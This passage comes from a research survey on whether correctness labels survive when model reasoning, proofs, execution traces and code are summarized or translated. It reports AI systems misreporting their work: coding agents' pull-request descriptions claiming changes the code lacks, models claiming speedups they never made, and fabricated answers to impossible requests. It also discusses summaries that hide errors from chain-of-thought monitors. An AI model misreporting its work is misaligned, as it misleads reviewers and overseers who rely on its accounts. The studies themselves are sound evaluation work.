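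The rule suits correctness labels well. Suppose experts read a model's full reasoning and find every step valid, and a developer shows their verdict beside a summary. The property being labeled is the validity of each step, and the artifact the experts checked is the raw reasoning. The link from the raw reasoning to the summary is only assumed, so under the proposed standard the summary's label is at best conditional until somebody tests that link.

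A correctness label may not stay valid when reasoning is summarized. Li and colleagues point out that a summary may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may add unsupported claims or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Their experiments covered only activations and raw reasoning, and they leave the effects of summarizing to future work.

In one of those experiments, three language models acted as a jury on analyses of possible security flaws in code. They saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, yet they labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses "incorrect". In one case the jury unanimously accepted a claim that null characters hidden in a string would make a program write past the end of its memory. The claim is wrong because the functions all stop at the same null character. If models accept a plausible but false account when they can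 see the full reasoning, a more coherent summary is unlikely to make them more critical.

### Right answers reached through an error

When a solution is summarized, a label on its final answer can easily stay valid, since summaries usually keep the answer. Labels on the reasoning are more likely to become invalid. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions and labelled the final answer separately from the first false step. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained an error.

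Summarizing these 24 solutions could remove an error or only hide it. Under the researchers' rule, a false claim counts as an error even if the model makes it while exploring an approach that it later abandons. A summary that leaves out the abandoned approach may be sound, in which case the label "contains an error" would be wrong for the summary. But if the answer depends on the faulty step, a summary that omits the step and keeps its result only hides the error.

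The figure of 24 is uncertain. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two language models separately labelled all 237 by debating each other. When both methods identified a faulty step, they picked the same one only 51.4% of the time. The lead author settled the disagreements, including the labels of 16 of the 24.

Yeadon and colleagues then had eight language models look for errors in the solutions. Among faulty solutions with a wrong final answer, telling the models the right answer raised the share they flagged by 30 percentage points. There was no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer. The researchers also told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct. These models flagged the same solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the right answer.

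So a model that checks reasoning can depend heavily on the conclusion, which is the part a summary is most likely to keep. A judge reading summaries might therefore be good at predicting whether answers are right but of little use for deciding whether the reasoning was sound. Yeadon and colleagues tested complete solutions, not summaries, so this is an inference from their results.

### What researchers have measured instead

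Nobody appears to have directly measured how often correctness labels stay valid after summarization, either for proofs or for model reasoning. Hattrori and colleagues come closest for proofs, but they started only from proofs that Lean had accepted, so their study can show valid arguments becoming invalid but not how often a summary repairs or hides a mistake. In a direct test, experts would judge summaries of both sound solutions and solutions with a known first error, without seeing the originals or their labels.

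Few studies compare summaries with full reasoning, and those that do don't measure whether correctness labels stay valid. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that full reasoning from one model helped monitors more than summarized reasoning from another, but the difference between the models may explain this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers monitoring of the full reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues also cite a 2026 evaluation in which Algaba and colleagues measured how much summaries and full reasoning help a reader predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit changed substantially with the strength of the reader and with whether the reader could see the question.

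A model's answer text can leave out information that appears in its longer reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), open models answered questions with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, the reasoning acknowledged the influence but the answer text did not. The answer text is not a summary of the reasoning, so this figure does not measure how often summaries leave out such information.

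Other researchers build summarizers that let a model continue a long problem without rereading all its earlier work. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) judges such summaries partly by whether the model that continues from them reaches the right answer. This is a sensible measure of usefulness, but a summary that corrects a mistake without saying so would score better than one that reports the mistake faithfully.

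The instructions for such summarizers also differ in what they require the summary to keep. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) has the model extract only the main outcome of each block of reasoning, which would reduce the cancellation proof to "x = 3". *MEMENTO* (2026) requires the summary to keep assumptions, constraints and the division into cases, and forbids the model to repair mistakes. A summary as short as "Assume x > 0; derived x = 3" would meet these requirements. It still isn't a proof, but it includes the condition under which its conclusion is true. Whether models obey such instructions needs testing, since LeanSide's translator repaired students' mistakes despite being told to preserve them.

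Human readers are unlikely to make up for what a summary loses. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten logic problems of the kind used in law school admission tests, with help from a language model. One group saw only the model's answers, another saw the full reasoning before each answer, and a third saw a summary beside each answer. The summaries significantly raised trust in the model, but those who saw them solved the problems no better than those who saw only the answers. All three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done.

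## Programs and execution traces turned into text

A language model's description of a program can be wrong even when the program's test results and recorded values are correct, just as a summary of a correct proof can be wrong.

### Why developers translate traces

An execution trace records the lines a program ran and the values its variables took. Traces are attractive training material for reasoning because every intermediate value comes from a real run and nobody has to label the steps. However, a raw trace looks very different from ordinary reasoning.

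In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) compared training a model on raw execution traces with training it on the same traces rewritten as prose. They built about 15,000 examples from Python programs about logic, mathematics and science, recorded each run with a debugging tool, and had the model Qwen3-32B rewrite the record as step-by-step prose. The smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 56.7% on seven tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning before training, 36.4% after training on the raw traces and 58.5% after training on the prose. The traces raised the score only after translation, which is the only stage whose correctness the run does not guarantee.

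### What three pipelines check

Two larger projects check individual examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built TracePile, a collection of 2.6 million step-by-step explanations of code. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, produced about 80 million descriptions of runs of ordinary Python functions and 115,000 descriptions of runs of programming contest solutions.

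| Pipeline | What the model turns into prose | Check on every example | Check after the last rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | a recorded trace | none described after translation | language models judge the quality overall |
| Chen and colleagues | code that the model follows step by step | variable states for algorithms, final result for mathematics | none described |
| Maimon and colleagues | a recorded trace | final output | the same check of the final output |

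Jung and colleagues told the translator to use the exact values in the trace but to write as if it had never seen the trace. They dropped programs that used random numbers, ran for more than five seconds or left a trace of more than 300 lines, but they did not filter the prose. Qwen3-32B, the model that had written the prose, judged that 98.3% of the texts reached the right answer. OpenAI's o3 then checked the steps of 200 texts and found no mistakes in 91.5% of them.

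If both figures describe the same kind of text, at least 6.8% of the texts reach the right answer despite a mistake in the reasoning. For CodeI/O, an earlier method in which a model follows the code without a recorded trace, the same subtraction gives at least 14.3%. One CodeI/O text lists the arrangements of the letters in "hrf" and includes "rhn" in an intermediate step, although its final list is right. Using a recorded trace therefore seems to reduce such mistakes but not eliminate them. It is not entirely clear which texts the judges read, because Jung and colleagues describe the figures as a test of their training data but caption them as results on LiveBench, a benchmark.

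Chen and colleagues check more by having the model that writes each TracePile explanation also list its results in a structured format. For algorithms, this list contains the successive states of a variable, and a script discards the example if they differ from a real trace. For mathematics problems, which make up 45% of the collection, the script can compare only the final result. The researchers then convert the structured lists back into prose, because models trained on the structured version gave malformed answers on other tasks. This conversion probably does little damage, since it only rewords results that have passed. A bigger gap is that the script does not check the explanation around those results.

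One of their printed examples contains a mistake in its explanation. The program searches a network of four nodes, and the task is to track the variable `pi`, which records, for each node reached, which node the search came from. All four listed states of `pi` are right. But the explanation says node 0 is finished while the search is at node 2, when the search is still working through node 0's neighbours. The mistake does not affect `pi`, because the code checks only whether a node is unvisited, so comparing `pi` with the trace cannot reveal it.

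Two other printed examples have similar faults. In one, a program converts a word to upper or lower case, and the explanation adds a step called "Appending Newline Character" that is not in the code. In the other, the explanation assigns "Bob Smith" to a variable that should hold a number. Python would stop with an error at the loop that counts up to this variable, but the explanation continues through the loop.

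Maimon and colleagues anticipate one cause of such faults. They warn the translator that bugs may stop the code from doing what its names suggest. The translator must follow the trace even where the program makes a mistake, and must not suggest a fix. These rules target the same tendency that leads autoformalizers to repair faulty proofs.

The researchers' check is weaker than their instructions. The translator states the function's output along with its explanation, and the researchers discard the example if that output is wrong. But the translator is given the trace, so it can probably copy the returned value from there even if its explanation is wrong. In one published example, a function looks for the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in the list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The explanation describes a running total as "incrementally adding 1" at each step, although the total stays at 1 throughout.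 The example passed because the stated output, 1, is right.

### A buggy function with the right answer

A short function shows how an explanation can hide a bug and still pass a check of the output.

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The function should return the largest number in a list. Because `best` starts at 0, the function returns 0 for a list of negative numbers such as −2, −1. For the list 3, 5, 4, `best` goes from 0 to 3 to 5 in the trace, and the function correctly returns 5.

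Suppose a translator writes this explanation.

> `best` starts as the first number, 3. The next number, 5, is larger, so `best` becomes 5. The last number, 4, is smaller, so the function returns 5.

The explanation describes how a programmer would normally write such a function, not what this one does. Its first sentence is false and hides the bug, because a function that started with the first number would also work for negative lists. The final value is right, so the explanation passes Maimon and colleagues' check. Nothing in Jung and colleagues' pipeline would stop it from entering the training data. The TracePile script would compare "3, 5" with the real states "0, 3, 5" and discard the example, but only if the task asked about `best`. The explanation would also pass if this were one of TracePile's mathematics problems.

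Comparing every value with the trace would still leave the explanation's reasons unchecked. An explanation could list 0, 3 and 5 correctly and add that 0 is a safe starting point for any list. No value in the trace contradicts that claim, because the trace covers only one list.

### Checking values inside the explanation

Some newer methods require the model to predict intermediate values. In *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), a language model inserts print statements into a program, and the model being trained must write reasoning before each one and predict the value it will print. A print statement after the first line of `largest` would expose the false explanation, because the program would print 0 where the explanation implies 3.

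*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents MIMIC, a system that uses recorded values to compute rewards. The reward is the fraction of a program's checkpoints that the model gets right. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.2% on general reasoning with this reward, 63.8% with a reward for the final answer only, and 61.4% with rewards from a process reward model trained on PRM800K. The gain over rewarding only the final answer is small, but the method needs no human labels. As with the print statements, the sentences between checkpoints remain unchecked.

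MIMIC also produces training text, and the correctness verdict must stay valid through two rewritings. A language model first turns a programming contest problem into a story about an everyday situation. The accepted contest program supplies the answer and the intermediate values, and a model turns these into reasoning in the language of the story. The program's answer is right for the story only if the story keeps every condition in the program. If the program lets each worker take at most one job and the story omits this limit, the recorded answer may be wrong for the story's question. The paper's main text describes no check of the finished story or reasoning against the program.

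Zhang and colleagues have some indirect evidence that many stories keep the problem intact. In a preliminary test, a model answered 42.2% of the story versions correctly, compared with 23.8% of the original contest problems, which it often tried to solve by writing code. A model would rarely reach the recorded answer if the story had changed the problem, so most of the stories it answered correctly are probably sound. The test can't show whether the rest are faulty or just difficult.

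Intermediate values deserve a separate check because models get them wrong more often than final outputs. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE*, use "superficial execution" for cases where a model gives a program's correct output without correctly working out the intermediate states. *ExecVerify* (2026) describes models that were trained only on inputs and outputs and narrated passes through a loop that the program skips. The most recent figures come from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), which covers 400 cases. The best result was 93.0% for final outputs on short inputs and 77.0% on longer ones, but below 66% on both tasks that required intermediate states. These models worked without a trace, so a translator that can read the values should have a lower error rate.

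Explanations with some false steps can still be good training material. After training on Maimon and colleagues' descriptions, Qwen2.5-7B correctly predicted the outputs of short functions 75.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for the same model trained without them. As with LeanPRM, this gain shows that the data is useful but not what share of it is true. A later section describes a more extreme experiment that used prose about an unrelated algorithm.

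### Summaries of deliberately altered code

A model that summarizes code without a trace has only the program's text, and familiar names and patterns can mislead it. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* by mutating programs. A mutation is a small edit that changes what a program does, such as removing a line, replacing a number or reversing a comparison. If the program's behaviour changes, an accurate summary should usually change too.

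One of their programs stores numbers in a heap, a list arranged so that the smallest element comes first. The original function returns the first element, `self.heap[0]`, and the altered version returns the last.

```python
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[-1]
```

GPT-4 summarized both versions as "This method returns the smallest element in the heap", which is true of the original but false of the altered version. The name `get_min` probably contributed to the error.

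The study covers 62 programs and 624 evaluations. GPT-4 summarized 324 altered versions of 12 programs that it had mostly written itself. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 then each summarized 150 altered versions of 50 programs written by people. The models received a request to explain the code in plain English, with no warning that it might be wrong.

Researchers read the summaries of the original and altered programs side by side and judged by hand whether they could identify the edit from the difference. Two of the researchers judged the first 324 cases independently and agreed 96.6% of the time. One researcher judged the other 300. The table shows how often the edit was identifiable in the programs written by people.

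| Kind of edit | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Line removed, repeated or moved | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Arithmetic or logical operator changed | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Value changed | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All 150 edits | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is mainly of historical interest. A single annotator's habits are unlikely to explain the large jump to 85.3%, since the same person judged both models. The exact level is less certain, because the researchers had made the edits by hand and may have recognised traces of them that an ordinary reader would miss.

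The human-written programs were also easier because most consist of a single function. On the other set, GPT-4's score fell from 76.5% for single functions to 33.3% for programs with one class (a unit that groups data with the functions that use it), 28.4% for programs with several classes and 17.3% for programs that run several parts at once. Khatib and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 on these harder programs, but they expect it to do worse on them than on single functions and better than GPT-4 did.

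### Old behaviour and missing detail

The study counts two faults as failures. One is a summary that states the old behaviour, as in the heap example. In another program, a standard sorting method, the researchers deleted a line that moved a counter forward, and GPT-4 still described the counter as moving. It also described a function as printing customers' wallet balances when the function now printed the contents of their shopping carts. The printed text still contained the word "Wallet", which seems to have influenced the summary more than the code did.

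In the other kind of failure, the summary is too vague to show the edit. One function follows a chain of links until it reaches an item that points to itself, then returns that item. The researchers changed `return i` to `return`, so the function returns nothing and the rest of the program breaks. GPT-4's summaries of both versions describe how the function finds the item but not what it returns, so the second summary omits the fault without clearly denying it.

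The difference matters when a developer applies a program's test result to its summary. Suppose the altered program fails its tests and the developer labels the summary "incorrect". If the summary states the old behaviour, it describes a sound program, so the label is wrong for the text. If the summary is vague, it may fit both versions, so the test result is little help in judging it. The share of missed edits, 14.7% for GPT-5.2, is therefore not the share of false summaries. A summary that misses the edit may be true but incomplete, and one that reveals it may be wrong about something else.

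In more than 48% of the cases in which the edit was identifiable, GPT-5.2 described the altered behaviour and also flagged it as an error, using words such as "bug" or "incorrect". Such summaries help readers most because they point out the problem. But Khatib and colleagues found many cases in which both models mentioned the altered detail and presented it as intended. They suspect that GPT-5.2 succeeds partly by noticing departures from well-known algorithms, which would help less with code that has no standard version.

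### Passing tests and true descriptions

A test result doesn't determine whether a description of the function is true. The altered `get_min` passes any test that uses a heap with one element, because the first element is also the last. A developer with no other test would record "passed" beside the false description "returns the smallest element". The function can fail a test with more elements, but "returns the last element in the list" would still be a true description of its behavior on any non-empty heap.

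A "passed" label covers only the inputs tested, as with the Python program for the sum from 0 to n. Most descriptions of a function also say what it does for other inputs, why it works, how fast it is or what else it changes, and ordinary output tests check few of these claims.

Tests may not check the false claim. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports how 17 models responded to coding requests that they should have refused. Nearly half of the made-up answers would fail when somebody tried to install, import or compile the code. Another 43% would compile and run, with a false claim as the only sign that they were made up. *Efficiency Hallucination* (2026) describes models that claim to have made code faster when they haven't. Such a change can pass the automatic tests, which often check only that the results are still right. The paper estimates at least 200 unverified claims in every 1,000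 such changes, but this figure is calculated from an assumed error rate.

Few studies measure how often descriptions of unaltered code are false. *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026) used a language model to list requirements that two software projects fulfilled, based on their code. People compared 114 of these requirements with the code and found that 7 (6.1%) described something the code did not do. The rate was 10.3% for one project and 1.8% for the other, a more complex program called Mattermost. Mattermost's lower rate may be due to better-organised code, but the checkers may also have missed errors because the program was more complex.

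Longer answers to harder questions contain more mistakes. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) put 15 questions about code to leading models of 2025. On average, the models made at least one false statement about the project or its libraries in 58.3% of their answers. OpenAI's o3 was among the best overall but made false statements in 10 of its 15 answers. Most of the models with the fewest false statements scored lower overall because they left out more of what the question required. Hattrori and colleagues' sentence templates for Lean proofs led to the same trade-off between saying too little and saying something false.

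None of these studies repeats the mutation test on models newer than GPT-5.2, and none measures how often a program's test verdict remains true of its description.

### Descriptions of changes by coding agents

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, with a title and a description for reviewers. Coding agents, AI systems that write and submit code on their own, also write these descriptions. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the description with the code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents and scored each pull request with a formula.

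score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file part checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, changed. The task part compares the wording with the kind of task, such as fixing a bug. The researchers counted the 406 requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 as mismatched.

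This rate covers only gross mismatches, because a description that mentions the right files but misstates what the new code does can score well. The formula also found only 54.8% of the clear mismatches in a sample of 600 requests labelled by people, and 74.2% of the requests it flagged were truly mismatched. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 550 requests (2.4%) would be mismatched. But the researchers chose the sample partly by score, so this estimate is rough.

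Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 fully or partly mismatched descriptions by hand. Of these, 45.4% claimed a change that the code did not contain, 22.0% understated the change, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or incomplete text. Such errors may arise when a description is assembled from the notes an agent writes after each small edit. If a later edit undoes an earlier one, the joined notes still include both. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) advises developers to train agents to describe the whole change instead.

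Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. Accepted requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge if flagged and 16.0 hours if not. Much of the gap in acceptance comes from GitHub Copilot, which submitted 234 of the 406 flagged requests and had only 3.4% of those accepted. For the other four agents together, the reported rates give an acceptance rate of about 62% for flagged requests and 82% for the rest.

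The link remained when the researchers accounted for the agent, the kind of task and the size of the change, but it doesn't show that a false description caused the rejection. They advise reviewers to check that the change is not empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Some flagged requests were therefore probably unfinished, and reviewers would have rejected them regardless of the description. Projects still merged 115 of the flagged requests, so some accepted code has a doubtful description.

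### Why high similarity can hide a contradiction

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, got a more reassuring result with requests from the same database. They compared each description with its code change in 24,014 merged requests by agents and 5,081 by people. The average similarity, measured with the model CodeBERT, was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, out of a maximum of 1. They conclude that agents' descriptions generally fit the code.

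The two results are compatible. Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged requests, and projects had rejected most of the requests that the other study flagged. Rare failures also barely change an average. The lowest similarity score for any agent's request was 0.72. If 1.7% of the descriptions had that score instead of 0.94, the average would fall by less than 0.004.

A false description can also get a high score. CodeBERT turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and the similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them.

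similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Texts about the same subject tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. "Returns the smallest element in the heap" and "returns the last element in the heap" differ by only one word, so their vectors are likely to be close. The score measures how related two texts are, and a statement is usually closely related to its contradiction.

A code change normally marks each added line with a plus sign and each deleted line with a minus sign. Ogenrwot and Businge removed these signs before computing the similarity, so the score cannot be used to detect when a description mistakes a deletion for an addition, or the reverse. Suppose one pull request adds a line that checks a password and another deletes the same line. Without the signs, both changes consist of the same text, so the description "adds a password check" gets the same score for both, although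 it is true only of the first.

The average score of 0.94 is also hard to interpret. The researchers report no scores for descriptions paired with the wrong code, and even the least similar of the 24,014 agent requests scored 0.72. If unrelated pairs also score around 0.9, this average is weak evidence of a good match.

Gong and colleagues tried using a similarity score of this kind, with a different model, to detect mismatched requests. It flagged 60% of the requests in their collection. In the sample that people had labelled, only 8.3% of the requests it flagged were mismatched, and it missed 21.4% of the mismatched ones.

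## Testing whether a translation preserved the meaning

Similarity scores are a poor test of a translation, because a claim and its contradiction can score almost the same. Better tests compare the claims in the two versions. These tests vary widely in the effort they require and in what they can establish, and a single mistranslated theorem can pass most of them.

### A theorem about a list that cannot exist

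The theorem comes from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work published by NIST, the US standards agency. It concerns the Fresnel integral C(z), a function of a complex number z. C is zero at infinitely many points whose real and imaginary parts are both positive. The library lists these zeros by increasing distance from 0 and gives formulas that approximate the real and imaginary parts of zeros far along the list.

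*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes an AI system's Lean version of this theorem. The Lean version assumes that the list contains every such zero, but orders the zeros by real part instead of absolute value.

The Lean theorem assumes that the zeros can be listed in order of increasing real part, but no such list exists. Far along the library's list, the zeros have large real parts and tiny imaginary parts. Swapping the two parts of a zero gives another zero, so some zeros have real parts as close to 0 as one likes. A list ordered by real part would have to start with the smallest, and there is no smallest. The theorem's assumptions therefore contradict each other, and Lean can prove any conclusion from them. The label "correct" is true of this Lean theorem but doesn't support the library's formulas.

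A faithful version has to restore the absolute value and also keep only one zero from each pair. A zero and its mirror image are equally far from 0, so a list in strictly increasing order of absolute value cannot contain both. The sentence about the ordering omits this second condition, just as the extreme value theorem omits "nonempty".

### Translating back into English

In a back-translation test, a model translates the Lean statement into English without seeing the original, and a model then compares the result with the original. *FMC* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this test to build a collection of olympiad problems in Lean. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the Lean statements, translated them back and made the comparison. Of 4,798 problems, 3,922 (82%) ended up with a statement that compiled and passed the test.

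The test missed many mistranslations. In a trial with 100 problems, 58 of DeepSeek-R1's statements compiled. The reported rates imply that 32 of these were right and 26 wrong, and that the comparison accepted 30 of the right ones and 13, or half, of the wrong ones. When GPT-4o-mini made the comparison, it accepted only 7 wrong statements, but also only 24 right ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 31 right statements and 23 wrong ones. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

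One wrong statement that passed was an inequality about the angle bisectors of a triangle. The Lean version required each angle to be between 0 and 180 degrees but did not require the three to add up to 180, so they need not belong to any triangle. The second translator probably hid the omission, because angles named A, B and C suggest a triangle, and a model that writes "in a triangle ABC" restores the missing condition.

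The two errors can cancel in the theorem about the sum from 0 to n. Suppose the first translator writes in Lean that twice the sum of the numbers below n is n(n + 1), which is false. If the second translator recognises the formula and writes "from 0 to n", the back-translation matches the original exactly even though the Lean statement is wrong.

Even a perfectly literal back-translation can hide an error. The false version of the extreme value theorem, which omits "nonempty", translates back into the original sentence. Comparing the two sentences reveals no difference because the English reader assumes the condition in both.

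Using different models for the different jobs should help. Xie and colleagues suspect that their results were inflated when one model did every job. GPT-4o-mini was stricter than DeepSeek-R1 about the other two models' translations, but it accepted 11 of its own translations, while DeepSeek-R1 accepted 10 of them. These numbers are too small to settle whether the results were inflated. Mei and Douglas had Gemini 3.1 Pro translate the Lean code back and GPT-5.5 judge the result, and they removed all comments from the code so that Gemini could not copy a description from them. The theorem about the Fresnel integral passed despite these precautions.

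### Models that read the Lean statement directly

A judge can skip the second translation and compare the Lean statement directly with the original English. The judge in *Sage* uses a checklist of missing, wrong and extra components. It does not count a condition as missing if Lean's type system already enforces it.

Patel and colleagues tested such judges on 200 statements and definitions from MathAtlas, their collection of graduate-level mathematics. The table compares the results with those on ConsistencyCheck, an easier set of school competition and undergraduate problems.

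| Judge | ConsistencyCheck | MathAtlas definitions | MathAtlas statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticLean, 14 billion parameters | 81.7% | 68.0% | 56.0% |
| CriticLean, 32 billion parameters | 82.6% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1% | 86.0% | 80.0% |

The smaller CriticLean model looks as good as the others on the easier problems but does little better than chance on graduate-level statements. GPT-5.2's lead may come partly from its instructions, which included examples from MathAtlas. All 200 Lean versions came from one translator, gpt-oss-120b, so the scores measure how well the judges catch that model's mistakes and may not apply to another translator's.

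More recent judges still miss a fair number of errors. In Mei and Douglas's tests, GPT-5.5 accepted 26 of 204 wrong statements in the undergraduate benchmark ProofNet. When it judged 16 statements per call, which is cheaper, it accepted 38 of the 204.

A judge is least likely to notice a mistake that it would have made itself. Zhao and colleagues give an example from a textbook exercise about ideals in the ring of 2 × 2 real matrices. An ideal is a set closed under addition and under multiplication by any element of the ring. The textbook's definition requires closure under multiplication from both sides, but for matrices Lean's `Ideal` requires it only from the left. The exercise's conclusion is true for the textbook's ideals and false for Lean's. A translator that treats the two definitions as the same writes `Ideal`, and a judge that does the same approves the translation. Zhao and colleagues'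 judge approved it even though its own record included the library's definition.

Such errors are correlated because they have a common cause, so adding a second judge helps only if it does not share the assumption.

### Linking phrases

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) requires the judge to link each phrase of the English to its counterpart in Lean and label each link faithful or unfaithful. If a required condition has no counterpart, the judge links it to nothing and labels that link unfaithful. The whole statement counts as unfaithful if any link is unfaithful. The links show which phrases the judge compared, which a single verdict on the whole statement does not.

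The FaithAlign benchmark has 460 items and 4,982 links, 750 of which are unfaithful. Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating it. Each item includes the definitions and conventions that the English depends on. Without such context, a reader could not detect the mismatch in, for example, a ProofNet exercise about a vector space V. The Lean version covers only complex vector spaces, but the textbook says much earlier that its vector spaces may be real or complex.

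GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, gave the right overall verdict in 93.1% of cases, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful items, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Its F1 score for defects, which combines the share of defects it found with the share of its reports that were right, was 47.8%.

The verdict may be all that matters for a correctness label, but missed defects matter a great deal when repairing a translation. In items with two defects, Astra found exactly one of them 68% of the time, compared with the 48% expected if finding one had no effect on finding the other. A system that fixes the reported defect and stops will therefore often leave the other in place.

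Feng and colleagues also tested how judges handle missing context. They withheld it from 146 items, which made 85 of them undecidable. Astra recognised only 28.2% of these as undecidable and gave a definite verdict on the rest. Yet when the researchers spelled out both possible readings, Astra judged both correctly in 96.9% of cases. It could therefore usually do the mathematics once the reading was specified, but without the context it often picked a reading and didn't flag the ambiguity. If a translator model picks the same reading, the two models will agree and the ambiguity will go undetected.

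### What a detailed audit adds to one judgement

Fyan, Zhao and colleagues' system takes the phrase-by-phrase approach further. A model breaks the English into objects, assumptions and claims before it receives any Lean. A program divides the Lean statement in the same way, and the model compares the matching parts. The program then grades each comparison from 0 to 3 and gives the statement the lowest of these grades, so the model never sets the final grade. An assumption with no match shows up as an omission.

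Zhao and colleagues compared this audit with a single direct judgement by the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 300 expert-labelled pairs from ConsistencyCheck. The revised labels in the table come from their stricter recheck of the same statements, described earlier.

| | Direct judgement | Detailed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original labels | 88.3% | 80.7% |
| Inconsistent statements accepted | 27 of 150 | 19 of 150 |
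| Consistent statements rejected | 8 of 150 | 39 of 150 |
| Accuracy, revised labels | 75.0% | 81.3% |
| Inconsistent statements accepted | 75 of 206 | 46 of 206 |
| Consistent statements rejected | 0 of 94 | 10 of 94 |
| Cost per statement | 0.007 yuan | 0.15 yuan |

Which method performs best depends on the labels. Under the revised standard, a statement passes only if it restates the text, apart from conversions that a reader sees at a glance. Of the 56 relabelled statements, 36 are equivalent to the text but it takes an argument to show this, 12 depend on an unstated reading or assumption, and 8 are not equivalent. A correctness label stays valid for the 36, because equivalent statements are either both true or both false. The revised labels therefore favour the audit more than they should for a developer who only wants to transfer correctness labels.

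Under the original labels, the audit's advantage in catching errors is also fragile. The audit produced no valid record in ten runs, which Zhao and colleagues counted as rejections. If they had counted those runs as acceptances, the audit would have caught 124 errors and the direct judge 123.

The audit costs about 21 times as much, but that is still only 0.15 yuan, or around two US cents. Zhao and colleagues argue that false alarms do little harm because the statement is just translated again, while a missed error can spoil every theorem that depends on it. That is reasonable for a library, although translating again could replace a correct translation with a wrong one, a risk that Xu and colleagues identified. A more practical advantage is that the audit identifies the part that differs, so the translator can repair it.

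### Proving that two formal statements are equivalent

If someone has already written a trusted Lean version of a statement, called a reference, a program can compare a new translation with it. The program tries to prove the reference from the new translation, then the new translation from the reference. If both attempts succeed, the two are logically equivalent.

Logical equivalence alone is too weak a test of whether a translation preserved the meaning, because any two theorems are logically equivalent. "5 is prime" would pass as a translation of "the square root of 2 is irrational". A stronger prover makes the problem worse, since it can prove more unrelated statements. A test named BEq therefore restricts how the prover may search for a proof and requires the proof of each statement to mention the other. *ITPEval* (2026) uses a variant of BEq to test translations between proof assistants.

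*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) presents BEq+, which tries a fixed series of Lean commands instead of asking a language model for a proof. On 3,752 labelled pairs, BEq+ recognised 48.3% of the correct translations, compared with 30.9% for a simpler version.

BEq+ seldom accepts a wrong translation in ordinary use, but it often does on pairs chosen to probe such tests. In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) ran it on 1,303 of Poiroux and colleagues' pairs with corrected labels. It accepted 238 pairs, of which 228 were equivalent, and missed another 141 equivalent pairs. On a separate set of 100 non-equivalent pairs assembled to probe such tests, it accepted 54. Such errors can occur when a proof names the other statement without really using it. *AIProver* (2026) describes a related failure, in which BEq+ accepts a special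 case of an easy theorem as equivalent to the theorem itself. For example, "3 + 0 = 3" could pass for "n + 0 = n for every n", because Lean can prove the general statement without help from the special case.

Li and colleagues restrict which steps may turn one statement into the other. The allowed steps include logical rearrangement, rewriting with an equation from the library, and substituting a value for a variable. After Lean checks the finished proof, a program audits it and rejects it if it contains any other step. When a language model wrote the proofs, the audit accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs and none of 104 non-equivalent ones. Without the audit, the model proved both directions for about two in five of the non-equivalent pairs under two of the four prompts.

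Recording the two directions of the equivalence separately, as *AIProver* does, is also useful. If only one direction holds, either proofs or refutations still carry over, depending on which one, by the earlier rule about stronger and weaker statements.

A failed equivalence test is weak evidence of a mistranslation. Zhao and colleagues found that BEq+ could not prove two Lean files equivalent when they differed only in the name of a structure, a kind of custom data type. A translation can also pass by repeating a mistake in the reference, and Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of ProofNet's 371 reference statements in Lean (31.8%). The test's main limit is that it needs a reference translation, which new text doesn't have.

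### Checking numbers and looking for contradictions

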